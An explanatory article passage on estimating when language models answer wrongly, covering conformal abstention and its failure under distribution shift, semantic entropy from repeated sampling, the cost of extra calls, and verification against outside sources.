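If a model is right on 60% of questions, and the system answers half of all questions while keeping 75% of the right answers, at least 0.75 × 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 90% of the released answers are right. The proof treats an estimate, the share of right answers in the labelled sample, as the true probability, so the bound is less exact than it looks when the sample is small. In the researchers' experiments on six datasets, which used the model's activations to help score its answers, 75% of released answers were right on average.

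Changing the cut-off doesn't help when a score misses errors that the model repeats in every sample. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in every sample on 6% of questions, and the developer wants to release wrong answers on at most 5%. Even a rule that requires complete agreement releases the wrong answers on that 6%, so the developer can meet the target with this score only by withholding every answer.

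### When the new questions are different

If users ask harder questions than those in the labelled sample, the guarantee no longer applies, and the system's output gives no sign of this. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) tests a related method, which removes doubtful claims from an answer to meet a target for accuracy. With Llama 3.2 3B scoring the claims, the method frequently missed its target on all three question sets when the labelled data came from a different distribution. Some scores that had been reliable with Qwen3-4B were not reliable with Llama. The paper concludes that developers must collect the labelled data with the same models they will deploy. A cut-off for a commercial model may therefore need recalibrating whenever the company updates the model.

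One remedy is to keep adjusting the cut-off as users report whether answers were right. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (Lee, Jung and Park, 2025) tested this on GPT-5.4, applying the cut-off to agreement among five samples and aiming for a 10% error rate among released answers. The 60,000 questions were a mix of trivia and harder questions from Google searches.

| Share of harder questions | Error rate among released answers |
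|---|---|
| 20% | 7.0% |
| 40% | 8.7% |
| 60% | 10.5% |
| 80% | 13.8% |

The system missed its target once harder questions were in the majority. The theorem allows an excess over the target that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of questions. It also covers the stream as a whole rather than each subject. Across these tests, the error rate was about 5% to 7% on trivia and 16% to 21% on the harder questions, whatever the mixture. A user who asked only harder questions would have seen a much higher error rate than the overall one.

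The method also depends on accurate feedback. In the experiment, a smaller model judged each answer against the reference answer. Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday usually doesn't know the date, so they cannot reliably report that the answer was wrong.

### Agreement and the model's own report

The best argument for repeated sampling is that it measures a model's behaviour rather than its statements about itself. Training can teach a model to write "95%" after every answer without changing how often the answers vary. A developer can compute the score without labelled examples, access to the model's activations or cooperation from the company that sells the model. In the GPT-4 biographies, varying answers exposed false claims that the model tended to call true when asked directly. Farquhar and colleagues concluded that language models have more information about their own ignorance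 than their answers to direct questions reveal.

However, agreement between samples shows only that an answer is stable, and a misconception that appears throughout the training text can produce a stable wrong answer. Reinforcement learning can distort this measure too, by making the samples agree more often without making the most common answer more likely to be right.

Farquhar and colleagues accept the limit. They designed semantic entropy for arbitrary errors, which they argued were a large part of all errors in 2024. That was reasonable for the models they tested. To check whether it holds for a current model, a developer would have to sample answers to questions like those its users ask and count how many of the errors repeat. Del and colleagues' results also weaken the case for ignoring a model's stated confidence, which added information that agreement among sampled answers lacked.

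### What the extra calls cost

| Method | Extra work |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | A short addition to the answer |
| Two-sample check | One more answer and one comparison |
| Semantic entropy with ten samples | Ten more answers and 9 to 45 comparisons |
| Semantic entropy on a biography | 18 short answers for each claim, plus comparisons |
| Conformal abstention | A labelled sample in advance, plus the cost of the score |
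| Check against a source | At least one search or lookup for each claim |

With ten samples, the program makes nine comparisons if all the answers agree, because it compares each of the others only with the first. If they all differ, it compares every pair, which takes 45 comparisons. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues reduce the number of comparisons by showing the model one answer alongside all the others and asking how many match it.

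In a blog post about the method, Farquhar and colleagues say that about five samples are enough and that the whole process takes roughly ten times the computation of a single answer. In a University of Oxford announcement, senior author Yarin Gal called this "a small price to pay" where reliability matters. That is persuasive for a one-sentence answer about a drug, but less so for a reasoning model, where each sample repeats the whole chain of reasoning. Del and colleagues allowed up to 60,000 tokens per sample.

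Repeated sampling need not increase the delay as much as the cost, because a program can request all the samples at once. The user then waits for the slowest sample and for the comparisons. Developers who can read a model's activations can instead use semantic entropy probes, which require less computation. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* describes these probes as keeping much of the method's ability to detect errors.

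### Checking against an outside source

A legal database can show that *Varghese* does not exist even if a model names the case in every sample. The main advantage of an outside check is that it can catch repeated errors that comparing samples would miss. SAFE, a method that Zhou and colleagues describe, extends this idea to long answers by splitting them into separate claims and having a model with a search tool verify each one.

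A system can also consult outside sources before it answers. *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* suggests composing medical answers from a pre-approved collection of documents, so that the system can decline to answer when the collection contains no evidence. The paper recommends several layers of protection, including semantic entropy.

These checks fail if the source is wrong, and repeating the question will not reveal the failure. When Zhou and colleagues gave models false passages, the models often answered wrongly in nearly every sample. To catch such an error, a developer has to compare the answer with a different source.

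Some questions, such as what an unusual clause in a new contract implies, have no source to consult. Repeated sampling can still reveal that the model's answers give three different interpretations of the clause.
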